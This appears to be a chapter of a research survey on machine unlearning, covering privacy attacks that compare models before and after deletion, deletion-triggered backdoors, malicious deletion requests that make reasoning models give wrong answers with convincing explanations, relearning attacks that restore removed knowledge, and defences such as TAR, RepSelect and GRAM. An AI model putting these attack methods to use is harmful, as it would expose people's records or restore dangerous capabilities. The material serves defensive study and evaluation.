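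Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, designed an attack for classifiers, models that assign an input to one of several classes. The attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the provider trained on it and then deleted it:

1. Collect similar data and train an imitation of the original model on part of it.
2. Delete one record at a time and retrain, which gives many imitation unlearned models.
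3. For each deleted record, note the class probabilities from both versions. Do the same for records that neither version ever saw.
4. Train a second classifier to tell these two groups apart, and apply it to the real models' probabilities for the target record.

Chen and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random deleted record above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a decision tree that predicted incomes, ordinary membership inference from the original model alone scored 0.497, while comparing the original model with the unlearned one scored 0.882. They describe the attack as relatively independent of overfitting (how much better a model does on its training data than on new data). But its success depended heavily on the type of model, and a small neural network trained on the same income data scored only 0.506. They suggest that trees are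 especially exposed because removing one record can change a tree's structure.

Publishing only the predicted label, without probabilities, stopped this attack, but Lu and colleagues (2022) found a way round that restriction. As Liu, Ye and colleagues describe it, the attacker distorts the input and watches how the labels from the two versions of the model change. The amount of distortion needed to change a label presumably substitutes for the missing probability, since a model that is more confident in its answer should need more distortion to change it.

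In PrivUB, Qian and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on ResNet-18, an image classifier, after exact retraining. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Attacker sees | Attack | Chest X-rays | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | Original model only | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| All probabilities | Chen's comparison of versions | 0.567 | 0.663 | 0.607 |
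| Highest probabilities | Chen's comparison of versions | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.605 |
| Label only | Original model only | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.505 |
| Label only | Chen's comparison of versions | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.502 |
| Label only | Lu's distorted inputs, first version | 0.813 | 0.680 | 0.937 |
| Label only | Lu's distorted inputs, second version | 0.805 | 0.632 | 0.910 |

With labels alone, Lu's attack was right 93.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, and Chen's was right 50.2% of the time. Lu's attack did better even when Chen's used full probabilities. An attacker who sees the probabilities also sees the label and could use Lu's attack, so Chen's result with probabilities understates what that attacker can do. Lu's attack probably needs many more queries for each record, and a fair ranking would have to include the number of queries.

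Qian and colleagues retrained from scratch, so the unlearned model in these tests had never seen the deleted records. The formal standard for unlearning, even with both of its tolerances at zero, covers only attackers who hold the finished model, not those who also have answers from the original. The attack works because the original model learned the record and the new one did not, so a high score doesn't show that knowledge remained after unlearning. A method that forgets more thoroughly could be more vulnerable to this attack than one that barely changes the model. To judge an unlearning method, a tester should run the same attack on the retrained reference and compare the results.

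Researchers have done little of this work on language models. Qian and colleagues tried membership inference on GPT-Neo-1.3B and report that Chen's attack carried over from image classifiers. Du, Wang and colleagues consider membership inference poorly defined for models that generate text, so in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) they fine-tuned Pythia-1.4b and OPT-1.3b to judge from a synthetic comment whether its author was young or old, or had a high or low income. This evidence comes from models with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, and Du's results come from models used as classifiers.

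In Du's simplest attack, the attacker sees one score per text from each version of the model and concludes that a text was deleted if its score changed by more than a set amount. The table shows how many deleted texts the attacker correctly identified while making one wrong guess, in a test on Pythia with 64 audited texts. Here $p$ is the probability of the text's label, and the KL method pushes the model's predictions on the deleted texts away from the original model's.

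| Score | Retraining | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 4.55 | 14.25 | 10.2 | 10.55 | 13.95 |
| $-\log p$ | 27.55 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 5.85 | 4.7 |
| $\log(p/(1-p))$ | 4.45 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 21.75 | 18.05 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more vulnerable than the approximate methods. Only the middle row supports this, but all three scores are functions of $p$, so an attacker who receives one can compute the others and use whichever works best. In the other two rows, retraining is the least vulnerable. With the best score for each method, retraining is the most vulnerable, at 27.55 against 21.75 for NPO. The conclusion therefore holds if the attacker can find out which score to use, for example by practising on imitation models.

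### People hidden by the average

Suppose a provider deletes 1,000 records, and a tester mixes them with 1,000 records that were never in the training data. An attack recognises 20 of the deleted records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest. It will be right about 1,010 times out of 2,000, or 50.5%. The deletion looks safe because this accuracy is close to chance, yet the attacker knows that 20 people's records were in the training data.

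These people show up in the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The tester tunes the attack to wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of the records that were never in the data, then measures the share of deleted records it still flags. In the example it flags 20 of 1,000, or 2%, while random guessing would flag 0.1%. The measure needs a large test, since a false-positive rate of 0.1% means one mistake in 1,000 unseen records. With only 64 texts, a rough substitute is to count the correct guesses when one mistake is allowed, as in the table above.

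Averages also hide people when the attack applies the same threshold to everyone. A model may give a common phrase a high probability even if it never saw the text, and an odd phrase a low one even after training on it. The per-record attacks of Hayes and colleagues avoid this problem. As Du and colleagues describe it, the tester trains many models that learned the record $x$ and then unlearned it, and many that never saw it. The tester fits a normal distribution to the scores of each group and asks which of the two better explains the score $s$ from the model under test:

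$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model once learned the record. Because this attack uses only the unlearned model, its success shows that unlearning left a trace, which the success of a before-and-after attack does not. After perfect unlearning, the two groups would have the same distribution. For the same reason, benchmarks use membership scores to grade forgetting.

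Du and colleagues think even this test is too lenient, because texts resemble one another and a model may treat an unseen text as familiar. They added deliberately mislabelled texts, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative, which a model can get "right" only if it has memorised them. On the test by Hayes and colleagues, gradient ascent appeared to cut the true-positive rate for OPT-1.3b at 0.1% false positives from 21.01% to 1.63%. On the mislabelled texts, the rate after unlearning was still 17.23%. These texts are a worst case by design, so the higher figure better reflects the risk to someone with a very unusual record than to the typical person who requests deletion.

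### Rebuilding the record

An attacker who has the weights from before and after the deletion may not need the record itself. Training on a record moves the weights by an amount that depends on the gradient of its loss, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. Deleting the record roughly reverses that movement, so the difference between the two sets of weights, $g^*$, estimates the gradient, apart from its sign and length.

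Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, used this to recover deleted images. They start from a dummy image $x'$, compute the gradient $g(x')$ that it would produce on the original model, and adjust the image until the two gradients point the same way:

$$\min_{x'} \; -\cos\big(g(x'), g^*\big) + \alpha\, TV(x').$$

The second term, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels to penalise noisy images, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Matching only the direction is useful because the attacker does not know how large a step the unlearning method took.

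The attack recovered recognisable objects when the provider had deleted one image with a single gradient step. It generally failed after exact retraining, because retraining also changes the weights at random. In an extreme case, with only eight images in the training set, some objects became recognisable even after retraining. Deleting many images at once made recovery harder. Hu and colleagues show five recognisable results, including a cat's eye, from a deletion of 128 images.

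Qian and colleagues also tested reconstruction after exact retraining, on a small image network, and got much better results. The table gives the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and deleted images, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

| Attack | Attacker has | Chest X-rays | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without the unlearned model | weights of the original | 0.499 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
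| Hu's gradient matching | weights of both versions | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.892 |
| Du's text attack, adapted to images | weights of both versions | 0.953 | 0.772 | 0.841 |
| Wang's attack (2025) | probabilities from both versions, extra data | 0.920 | 0.908 | 0.970 |

Cosine similarity makes the rebuilt images look better than they are, since the baseline already scores 0.656 on CIFAR-10. The average squared error is more informative. It fell from 0.265 for the baseline to 0.062 for Hu's attack. In Hu's own CIFAR-10 test with eight training images, the average error after retraining was 0.233. If both papers scaled their pixels in the same way, the two tests must differ in something important, perhaps the size of the training set or the randomness in retraining. Until that difference is identified, it is not safe to assume that exact retraining prevents reconstruction.

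Wang's attack did best on two of the three datasets without access to weights, but it needs an additional dataset and the model's architecture. Extra data can make up for a lack of access to weights, so reconstruction attacks can't be ranked by access alone.

A user may learn what kind of data the provider removed without reconstructing any of it. Hu and colleagues made ten images per class that the original model classified with near certainty, then ran them through the unlearned model. They guessed that the removed data came from the class whose confidence fell most. When the provider had removed an entire class, they guessed correctly for all ten classes after approximate unlearning and for nine after retraining. When it had removed only a tenth of a class, they guessed correctly for nine classes after approximate unlearning and for three after retraining.

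Text is harder to rebuild than images because an attacker can't gradually change one word into another. Du and colleagues instead adjust a candidate text's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside a model. They do this until the text's gradient under the unlearning method matches the change in the weights, while keeping the embeddings within the range that real tokens have. Then they convert the embeddings back into tokens. Unlike Hu's attacker, theirs must know which unlearning method the provider used.

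Each model was trained on 1,000 synthetic comments, one of which was then deleted. On the age dataset, the attack on Pythia after gradient ascent recovered 81% of the words and 67% of the pairs of neighbouring words. On OPT the figures were 44% and 18%, so the word order was mostly lost, though the recovered words can still expose a name or an illness. These results cover four approximate unlearning methods and a single deleted text. A provider that handles many deletion requests in one update, or updates the model for other reasons at the same time, would probably be harder to attack.

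### Harm to the records that stay

Deletion can also expose people who did not request it. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (*The Privacy Onion Effect*, 2022) measured how easily an attacker could tell that each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images was in the training data. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, retrained, and ran the attack again.

At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain after the removal. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000. The removal lowered the overall rate but made the remaining images roughly six times as exposed as before.

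Carlini and colleagues think this happens because an image is unusual only relative to the others in the training set. Once the strangest images are gone, the next strangest stand out, and the model memorises those instead. Two separate sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores for each image, so the effect wasn't measurement noise. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 safest ones, left the attack's success almost unchanged, so the effect didn't come from having less data either.

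This last result seems to conflict with PrivUB. Qian and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training data, retrained, and found that many of the remaining records became more exposed. Both findings can be true, since an overall rate can stay the same while some records become more exposed and others less. But estimates for single records also vary by chance, so many would rise if a tester measured everything twice without deleting anything. That control would also help interpret Hayes and colleagues' finding that unlearning increased leakage for more than half of the undeleted examples.

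People who learn that their records are exposed have the most reason to ask for deletion, so a provider that honours their requests may be creating the onion effect without an attacker. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes a more deliberate threat. Users who request a deletion typically have access to the model before and after it, and by comparing the two they can infer more accurately whether other people's records are still in the training data. Checking for either problem on a large language model would take a great deal of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small models for their main experiment, at 16 seconds of GPU time each, and nobody can do that with a model that takes months to train.

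### Requests designed to do damage

A provider can reject deletion requests that contain altered data by checking them against its training data, for example by comparing hashes (short digital fingerprints of the records). The attack in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) passes this check because the attacker asks to delete exactly the data they contributed.

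The attacker uses dataset condensation, which packs information from many training examples into a few artificial ones, and offers these as training data. The artificial examples improve the model, so tools that look for poisoned data don't flag them. The attacker later asks for them to be deleted. Ma and colleagues report that unlearning no more than 1% of the training data in this way lowered accuracy by up to 50%, without the attacker knowing the model or the unlearning method.

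They present this as an attack on approximate unlearning, and it would probably be much weaker against exact retraining. A retrained model would lose only what the attacker's data added, and would still learn from everyone else's data. An approximate method that tries to undo the effect of the condensed examples can also damage what the model learned from other people's data.

Exact retraining offers no such protection against a backdoor that a deletion activates. Liu, Ye and colleagues describe the usual design:

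1. The attacker contributes poisoned examples, which teach the model to misbehave when a trigger appears, and mitigation examples, which cancel that lesson. The mitigation examples can be the same altered inputs with their correct labels.
2. The provider trains on both, along with everyone else's data, and the model behaves normally.
3. The attacker asks the provider to delete the mitigation examples.
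4. The provider complies, and the poisoned examples take effect.

The more faithfully the provider carries out the deletion request, the closer the model comes to one trained on the poison without the antidote. Several research groups have succeeded with such attacks. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that researchers have also shown that a hidden trigger can restore knowledge that a language model appeared to have unlearned.

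Other poisoned data increase the computation needed for deletion. Some approximate methods track their accumulated error and retrain the model fully once the error passes a limit. An attacker can contribute data that raise the error quickly when deleted, so the provider has to retrain more often.

The 2026 attack on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, needs no poisoned training data. Its goal is a wrong answer with a convincing explanation, since a user might notice an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* treats this as a question of which training examples to delete. Let $J$ measure how likely the model is to produce the attacker's chosen reasoning and answers, and let $\ell(\theta; s_i)$ be the loss on training example $s_i$, which unlearning by gradient ascent pushes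 up. The attacker sets $\omega_i$ to 1 for each example to delete and to 0 for the rest, and maximises

$$\Big\langle \nabla J(\theta),\; \sum_i \omega_i \nabla \ell(\theta; s_i) \Big\rangle.$$

The expression is large when the update that unlearns the examples also moves the model towards the attacker's outputs. Because it is a sum, the attacker can score each example separately and request deletion of those with the highest scores. Long explanations would spread the effect over too many words, so $J$ gives extra weight to a few influential words, such as "excellent" when the attacker wants to make a negative review look positive.

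A stronger version adds a string of 20 tokens to every example in the request. The researchers tried both versions on two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. An attack counted as a success only if the answer was wrong and another model, GPT-5-mini, rated the reasoning as coherent. When the request covered 5% of the training data, the stronger version succeeded three times as often as an attack using a random string. Each test had 20 target reviews, so a single review changes the success rate by five percentage points.

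In another experiment, the attacker degraded a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning while its answers stayed at least as good as before. Raising the share of deleted data from 2% to 10% increased the loss in reasoning quality from 0.4 to 0.7 of the original score. The attack also worked on ordinary language models. Mistral-7B lost nearly all of its ability to answer the targeted TOFU questions after unlearning with RMU, but random deletions of the same size also reduced that ability by about 38%. Without this control, damage caused by the unlearning method would be attributed to the attack.

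How realistic these attacks are depends on which deletion requests the provider accepts. The first version passes a hash check, but the attacker needs to know the training data and have the right to delete up to 5% of it, which is far more than one person's records in most datasets. The version with the added string fails the check because the altered examples match nothing in the training data. The black-box version also fails, because the attacker has the target model unlearn examples picked from a different dataset, Twitter posts. Its transfer scores of 0.85 and 0.94 between models are fractions of the highest success rate in that experiment, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

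## Which defences to include and how to test them

Most robust unlearning methods simulate an attack during unlearning and adjust the model until that attack recovers less of the unlearned knowledge. A developer choosing among them needs to know which attack each method simulates, because the protection may not extend to other attacks.

| Defence | Target attack | What it does during unlearning |
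|---|---|---|
| NPO+SAM | relearning | trains against a small worst-case change to the weights |
| TAR | fine-tuning attacks, including relearning | trains against whole simulated fine-tuning runs |
| RMU+LAT | adversarial prompts and changed activations | trains against worst-case changes to the activations |
| AdvNPO, AdvRMU | adversarial prompts | the same as RMU+LAT, with NPO or RMU as the base |
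| NPO+IRM | unrelated fine-tuning | penalises a model that training on an unrelated dataset would change |
| Representation compression | before-and-after attacks | reduces what the model's activations reveal about the deleted data |
| RepSelect | relearning | avoids the directions in which relearning works fastest |

### Unlearning against a simulated attacker

The first four rows of the table share one objective, which adds an opponent to the usual unlearning loss:

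$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta, \delta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)\Big].$$

The opponent chooses the change $\delta$, within a size limit $\rho$, that raises the forget loss most and so recovers the most knowledge. The developer then looks for weights $\theta$ at which even this change recovers little knowledge. The methods differ in what $\delta$ changes.

In NPO+SAM, $\delta$ is a change to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, had seen NPO fail on Zephyr-7B after a single pass over a few dozen forget-set texts. Simulating a relearning run before every update would be slow, so they borrowed a shortcut from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique for helping models do well on new data. It replaces the worst change with one step along the gradient:

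$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|}, \qquad \ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|.$$

The method lowers both the forget loss and its slope, as the second formula shows. For example, a slope of 3 with $\rho = 0.1$ adds 0.3 to the loss. Where the slope stays near zero, the loss surface (the forget loss as a function of the weights) is flat, so small changes to the weights recover little of the forgotten knowledge.

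Real attacks move the weights well beyond the radius $\rho$ that SAM trains against. In their benchmark study, Fan and colleagues tried values of $\rho$ from 0.001 to 0.1, and relearned with a learning rate of 0.00002. Adam, the usual optimiser for such training, changes every weight by roughly the learning rate in its first step. In a model with 8 billion weights, that step covers a distance of about $0.00002 \times \sqrt{8 \times 10^9} \approx 1.8$, or 18 times the largest $\rho$. For SAM to help against relearning, the loss surface must stay fairly flat far outside this radius, which the objective does not guarantee.

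TAR prepares for larger changes, because $\delta$ is the result of a whole fine-tuning attack. The limit on the opponent is then the set of attacks that the developer simulates, not a distance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats three steps:

1. Run a simulated fine-tuning attack on the current model.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded, using a "tamper-resistance loss".
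3. Update the weights from before the attack to lower that loss, while a retain term protects utility.

This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to respond in a chosen way to later training. An exact version of step 3 would have to trace the effect of each starting weight through every step of the attack, which may be infeasible. TAR instead treats the attack's total effect on the weights as a fixed shift, so it can apply the gradient measured after the attack directly to the pre-attack weights. The choice of loss proved crucial in TAR's experiments, which compared a loss that makes the right answer improbable with one that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible.

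RMU+LAT (LAT stands for latent adversarial training) and AdvNPO apply $\delta$ to the activations. Yuan and colleagues, who designed AdvNPO, reason that any adversarial prompt has to work by shifting the activations. They therefore add a vector to one layer's activations, optimise it for a fixed number of steps to bring back the forgotten answer, and update the model with the vector in place. This is much faster than searching for strings of tokens. On RWKU and MUSE, they report that AdvNPO improved forgetting by more than 53.5% and reduced the knowledge closest to the target by less than 12%.

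The training for this defence uses no suffixes, although Qian and colleagues call it adversarial suffix training in PrivUB. Yuan and colleagues used suffixes only to test the result, which makes their test more convincing because the model had not been trained on that attack. AdvRMU, also in PrivUB, applies the same idea to RMU, so it is closely related to RMU+LAT.

### Defences without a simulated attacker

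Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a model to be optimal for several datasets at once. For unlearning, the extra dataset is unrelated to the forget set. If the unlearned model is already nearly optimal for that dataset, fine-tuning on it should hardly change the weights. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses one such dataset and reports an average robustness gain of 23% over RMU across six fine-tuning tasks.

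Representation compression is a defence against before-and-after attacks, which can succeed even after exact retraining. It minimises the mutual information between the model's internal representations and the deleted data, which should make the model respond more alike to a deleted record before and after unlearning. Qian and colleagues list it as a defence for deep learning models other than language models, so providers can't yet assume that it works for language models.

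RepSelect relies on the finding that relearning mostly reverses changes along a few strong directions, which many texts share. Sondej and colleagues measured this in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Within the directions they analysed, a relearning attacker made 34% of its weight change along the top 50. Existing unlearning methods made 33% to 41% of theirs there, and RepSelect about 6%. It works as follows:

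1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, to bring out behaviour that the model might not otherwise show.
2. With the adapter active, compute the gradient on the forget set for each weight matrix in the feed-forward layers, and find its 512 strongest directions.
3. Shrink the gradient along those directions.
4. Discard the adapter and apply the filtered gradient in a single update.

For an activation vector $a$, the shrinking in step 3 amounts to

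$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{512} \left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right) \langle a, v_i \rangle\, v_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $v_i$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ that of the weakest of the 512. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps a twentieth of its share. The adapter made no difference on WMDP, but leaving it out cost 14% to 66% of the benefit on the other three datasets, which covered facts about famous people, flattery and cruelty to animals.

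### How the defences did in other people's tests

SAM has had the most outside testing, and the results are discouraging. Qian and colleagues relearned WMDP's biology material from part of the forget set, varying the number of texts. SAM offered some resistance when the attacker had few texts, but its effectiveness fell sharply as the number grew. Some of that decline may reflect the model learning the facts anew rather than recovering them, and measuring how much requires a comparison with a model that never knew them.

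Sondej and colleagues compared NPO+SAM with plain NPO, limiting both to the same damage to ordinary predictions. After relearning, the Llama model unlearned with NPO+SAM gave the right answers an average probability of 15.6%, against 14.8% for plain NPO, so SAM did not help. However, they used settings tuned for plain NPO and tried only two values of $\rho$, so SAM might do better with its own tuning.

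Fan and colleagues' benchmark reports more favourable results for robust designs. Adding one consistently improved resistance to both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning, except for RMU+LAT. Most of the robust designs also resisted jailbreak prompts much better. But Fan and Liu worked on both the benchmark and NPO+SAM, so NPO+SAM's good result there is not an independent test.

RMU+LAT showed no consistent improvement over plain RMU. To find out why, Fan and colleagues plotted the forget loss around the unlearned Llama-3-8B models. The loss surface was noticeably smoother around the TAR model and irregular around RMU+LAT. They conclude that RMU+LAT is only locally robust, meaning that it resists the changes it trained on, but a somewhat different change can bring the knowledge back. They compare it to adversarial logit pairing, an older defence for image classifiers that researchers criticised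 for the same weakness.

This explanation is plausible but rests on plots of two models and an analogy. SAM aims directly for smoothness but did not beat plain NPO in Sondej and colleagues' test, which suggests that smoothness is not the main thing that matters. Xiao and colleagues' work suggests this may be because SAM still makes most of its changes along the strong directions, where relearning easily reverses them.

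Xiao and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Sondej and Yang, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes the strong directions from the gradient much as RepSelect does. Their own method, MCU, removes the strong directions from the loss instead. MLP Breaking, another unlearning method, pushes the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original values. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning on the other questions.

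| Base method | Alone | With MCU | With CIR | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.9 | 50.5 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 52.0 | 37.2 | 31.6 |

The original model scored 57.6%. CIR helped both methods, though it helped RMU much less, so the idea behind RepSelect has some support from outside the group that developed it. RepSelect itself still needs an independent test.

Qian and colleagues also conclude that existing defences have limited effect, and that altered prompts are easier to defend against than altered weights. The second conclusion seems right, since an attacker with the weights can keep training for as long as the budget allows. However, they tested AdvNPO and AdvRMU against altered prompts, and NPO+SAM and TAR against altered weights, so the defences may explain part of the difference. Testing every defence against both kinds of attack would separate the two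 effects.

### Attacks designed around the defence

A defence can look strong because it was tested with the same attack it was trained against. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, NPO+IRM used GSM8K's mathematics problems as its unrelated dataset. It went through 48 problems in each of 125 unlearning steps, or 6,000 in all. GSM8K was also one of the three datasets in the unrelated fine-tuning attack, so an average over the three includes a dataset NPO+IRM had trained on. The results for film reviews (SST-2) and sentence pairs (MNLI) are better evidence of its robustness.

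Tuning can have the same effect without any simulated attack. Sondej and colleagues put five worked examples before each WMDP question. The Llama model unlearned with RepSelect then scored 0.001, against 0.511 for NPO and 0.517 for the original model. They had chosen every method's settings to minimise the score under this same attack. The comparison between methods is still fair, but a developer who tunes against relearning, as Sondej and colleagues did in their main experiments, may not get the same protection against prompting attacks.

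Adaptive testing assumes that the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. It has two parts: an attack aimed at the defence's own mechanism, and a search over the settings of ordinary attacks. RepSelect shows why the first part matters. Sondej and colleagues prove that if an attacker's update has the same structure as the forget-set gradient, only a fraction

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

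of it can interfere with the unlearning, where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ and the unlearning avoids the top $k$. If those directions hold 90% of the total, the attacker wastes 90% of the update. An attacker who knows this would avoid the same directions, and the proof would no longer apply.

They built two such attacks. One estimates RepSelect's strong directions from the attacker's own texts and, like RepSelect, shrinks its updates along them. On the Llama model, it raised the probability of the correct biology answers from 1.7% to 2.3%, while ordinary relearning raised it to 3.3%. The other attack removes the top 512 directions and trains only in the remaining ones. With the best of three step sizes, it reached 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary relearning in the same test.

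These results are encouraging, but an adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one doesn't test the defence any further, because a real attacker would use the standard one. RepSelect's designers also devised both attacks themselves, and they invite others to devise more. A stronger attack might alternate between ordinary relearning and training in the weaker directions.

The table suggests an adaptive attack for each defence, along with the settings to search.

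| Defence | Attack aimed at its mechanism | Settings to search |
|---|---|---|
| NPO+SAM | relearning that moves the weights far beyond $\rho$ | number of texts, steps, learning rate |
| TAR | fine-tuning unlike the simulated runs | optimiser, learning rate, length, type of text |
| RMU+LAT, AdvNPO, AdvRMU | changes at layers that the training left alone, or larger changes | layer, size of the change |
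| NPO+IRM | relearning, and unrelated tasks in a very different format | dataset, steps, learning rate |
| Representation compression | a membership classifier trained on imitation models that use the same defence | queries per record, number of imitation models |
| RepSelect | training mainly in the weaker directions | number of directions removed, step size |

Searching over settings can matter as much as using a special attack, as Deeb and Roger showed with their wide search against RepNoise. The tester should run the same search on every defence and report the best attack found for each.

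### Reference rows for every comparison

Sondej and colleagues' test of SAM also shows how a missing row can mislead. The original model scored 16.8% after relearning, so with only that row for comparison, NPO+SAM would look like a small success. The row for plain NPO shows that the SAM part contributed nothing. Every comparison therefore needs these rows, each put through the same attacks as the defences:

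- **No defence:** the original model, to show what the attack does to a model that has forgotten nothing.
- **Plain unlearning:** the same base method without the robust part, such as NPO for NPO+SAM and RMU for RMU+LAT.
- **Never had the knowledge:** the retrained reference or, where that is too expensive, a control on facts that the model cannot have learned.

The last row shows the lowest score a defence could reasonably reach. RepSelect scored 3.8% after relearning, far below 16.8%, but without a Llama model that never saw the WMDP material, nobody knows whether a perfect defence would have scored 3% or 1%.

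### Keeping the knowledge out or in a removable part

Data filtering removes unwanted texts before training, so the developer has no knowledge to remove later and an attacker has none to uncover. An attacker can still train the model on them, however. Filtering is also expensive for a company that wants one model with virology for vetted laboratories and another without it for the public, because it has to pay to train both.

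Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) get around this by putting each sensitive subject in a part of the model that the developer can remove. The method comes from Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic. It adds a small module for each subject to every feed-forward layer. The training then depends on the text:

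- On general text, the general weights learn as usual. Now and then a random module is switched on too, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
- On virology text, the virology module is active and always learns. The general weights learn from only some of these batches.

After training, the developer can delete the virology module or switch it on for trusted users. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules switched on or off. Anthropic's summary, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes the general weights as frozen while the model trains on sensitive text. But in the paper's main test, half of the batches of sensitive text still updated those weights, so some of the knowledge could be stored outside the module.

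Roland and colleagues tested how well GRAM resists fine-tuning attacks. They trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, plus small amounts of material on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and some Lisp code to stand in for a specialised codebase. The test includes all three reference rows: a model trained on everything, the same kind of model after unlearning with a method called MaxEnt, and models trained on filtered data. The attacker fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from the removed subject. GRAM with the module removed resisted about as well as filtering, while the attack mostly reversed MaxEnt's unlearning. MaxEnt is only one unlearning method, so this doesn't show that GRAM would beat RepSelect.

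The score in these tests is the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a subject's texts as well as the model trained on everything did after 60% of its training. Even perfect removal does not bring the ratio to zero, because knowing general English helps a model predict texts on any subject. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with its deadlines module removed scored 0.61.

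The researchers then repeated the comparison of GRAM with filtering at seven model sizes: 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters, then 2 and 5 billion. Each model kept virology and lost the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and for both methods performance on the missing subjects fell further behind as the models grew. At 5 billion parameters GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues call an anomaly and attribute to its settings. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, so they can't tell how much scores at those sizes vary by chance. They did not test post-hoc unlearning in this experiment.

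Resistance to fine-tuning also grew with model size, but the attack always used about half a million tokens. If the training data grew in proportion to the model, that was about 20% of the full model's training data on each subject at 50 million parameters, and only 0.2% at 5 billion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the attack being relatively smaller for the larger models. An attack that grew with the model would be a harder test.

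A simpler design did nearly as well as GRAM in most tests. It trains a general model on filtered data, freezes it, and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects had to be switched on together, and when the developer had labelled only half of the training data. With half the labels missing, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Filtering misses any text without a label, whereas GRAM's modules seem to absorb much of the unlabelled text on their subject. Since nobody can label a web-sized dataset perfectly, this tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's most useful property.

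Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never. The tests measured only how well the models predict text. Roland and colleagues do not know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to ordinary science for any method to isolate.

Neither filtering nor GRAM helps a provider that receives a deletion request for one person's records after training, unless it had already set those records apart. A comparison should therefore list filtering and GRAM separately from the unlearning methods. Only a developer who has not yet trained the model can choose between the two groups.

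## Measuring how much knowledge is left

Whether a defence seems to work depends partly on how the tester scores the answers. The Allen Institute for AI's page *Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which the same model looked successfully unlearned on one measure but not on another. These discrepancies were greater in larger models. Testers using different measures could therefore rank the same defences in opposite orders, even if neither made a mistake.

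### What each measure responds to

Suppose a model must forget where an invented author was born. The reference answer is "The author was born in Lima", and each word counts as one token.

ROUGE measures word overlap, for instance as the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's reply. If the reference answer is "The author was born in Lima", the wrong reply "The author was born in Cairo" scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83, while "Her birthplace is Lima", which reveals the correct answer, scores 1 out of 6, or 0.17.

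Answer probability requires no reply from the model. The tester reads off the probability that the model gives to the reference answer and corrects it for length:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

If the model gives the first five words a probability of 0.9 each and "Lima" only 0.001, the score is 0.29. If it also gives "Lima" 0.9, the score is 0.9. The score therefore keeps about a third of its value even when the model gives almost no probability to the one word that matters. The score also covers only one wording, which may be the one that unlearning suppressed, so some testers use the probability of a reworded answer instead.

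TOFU's truth ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers with the probability it assigns to the right one. Filler words such as "was born in" appear in all of these answers, so their effect mostly cancels out. But a broken model that assigns every answer the same low probability gets about the same ratio as a model that never learned the fact.

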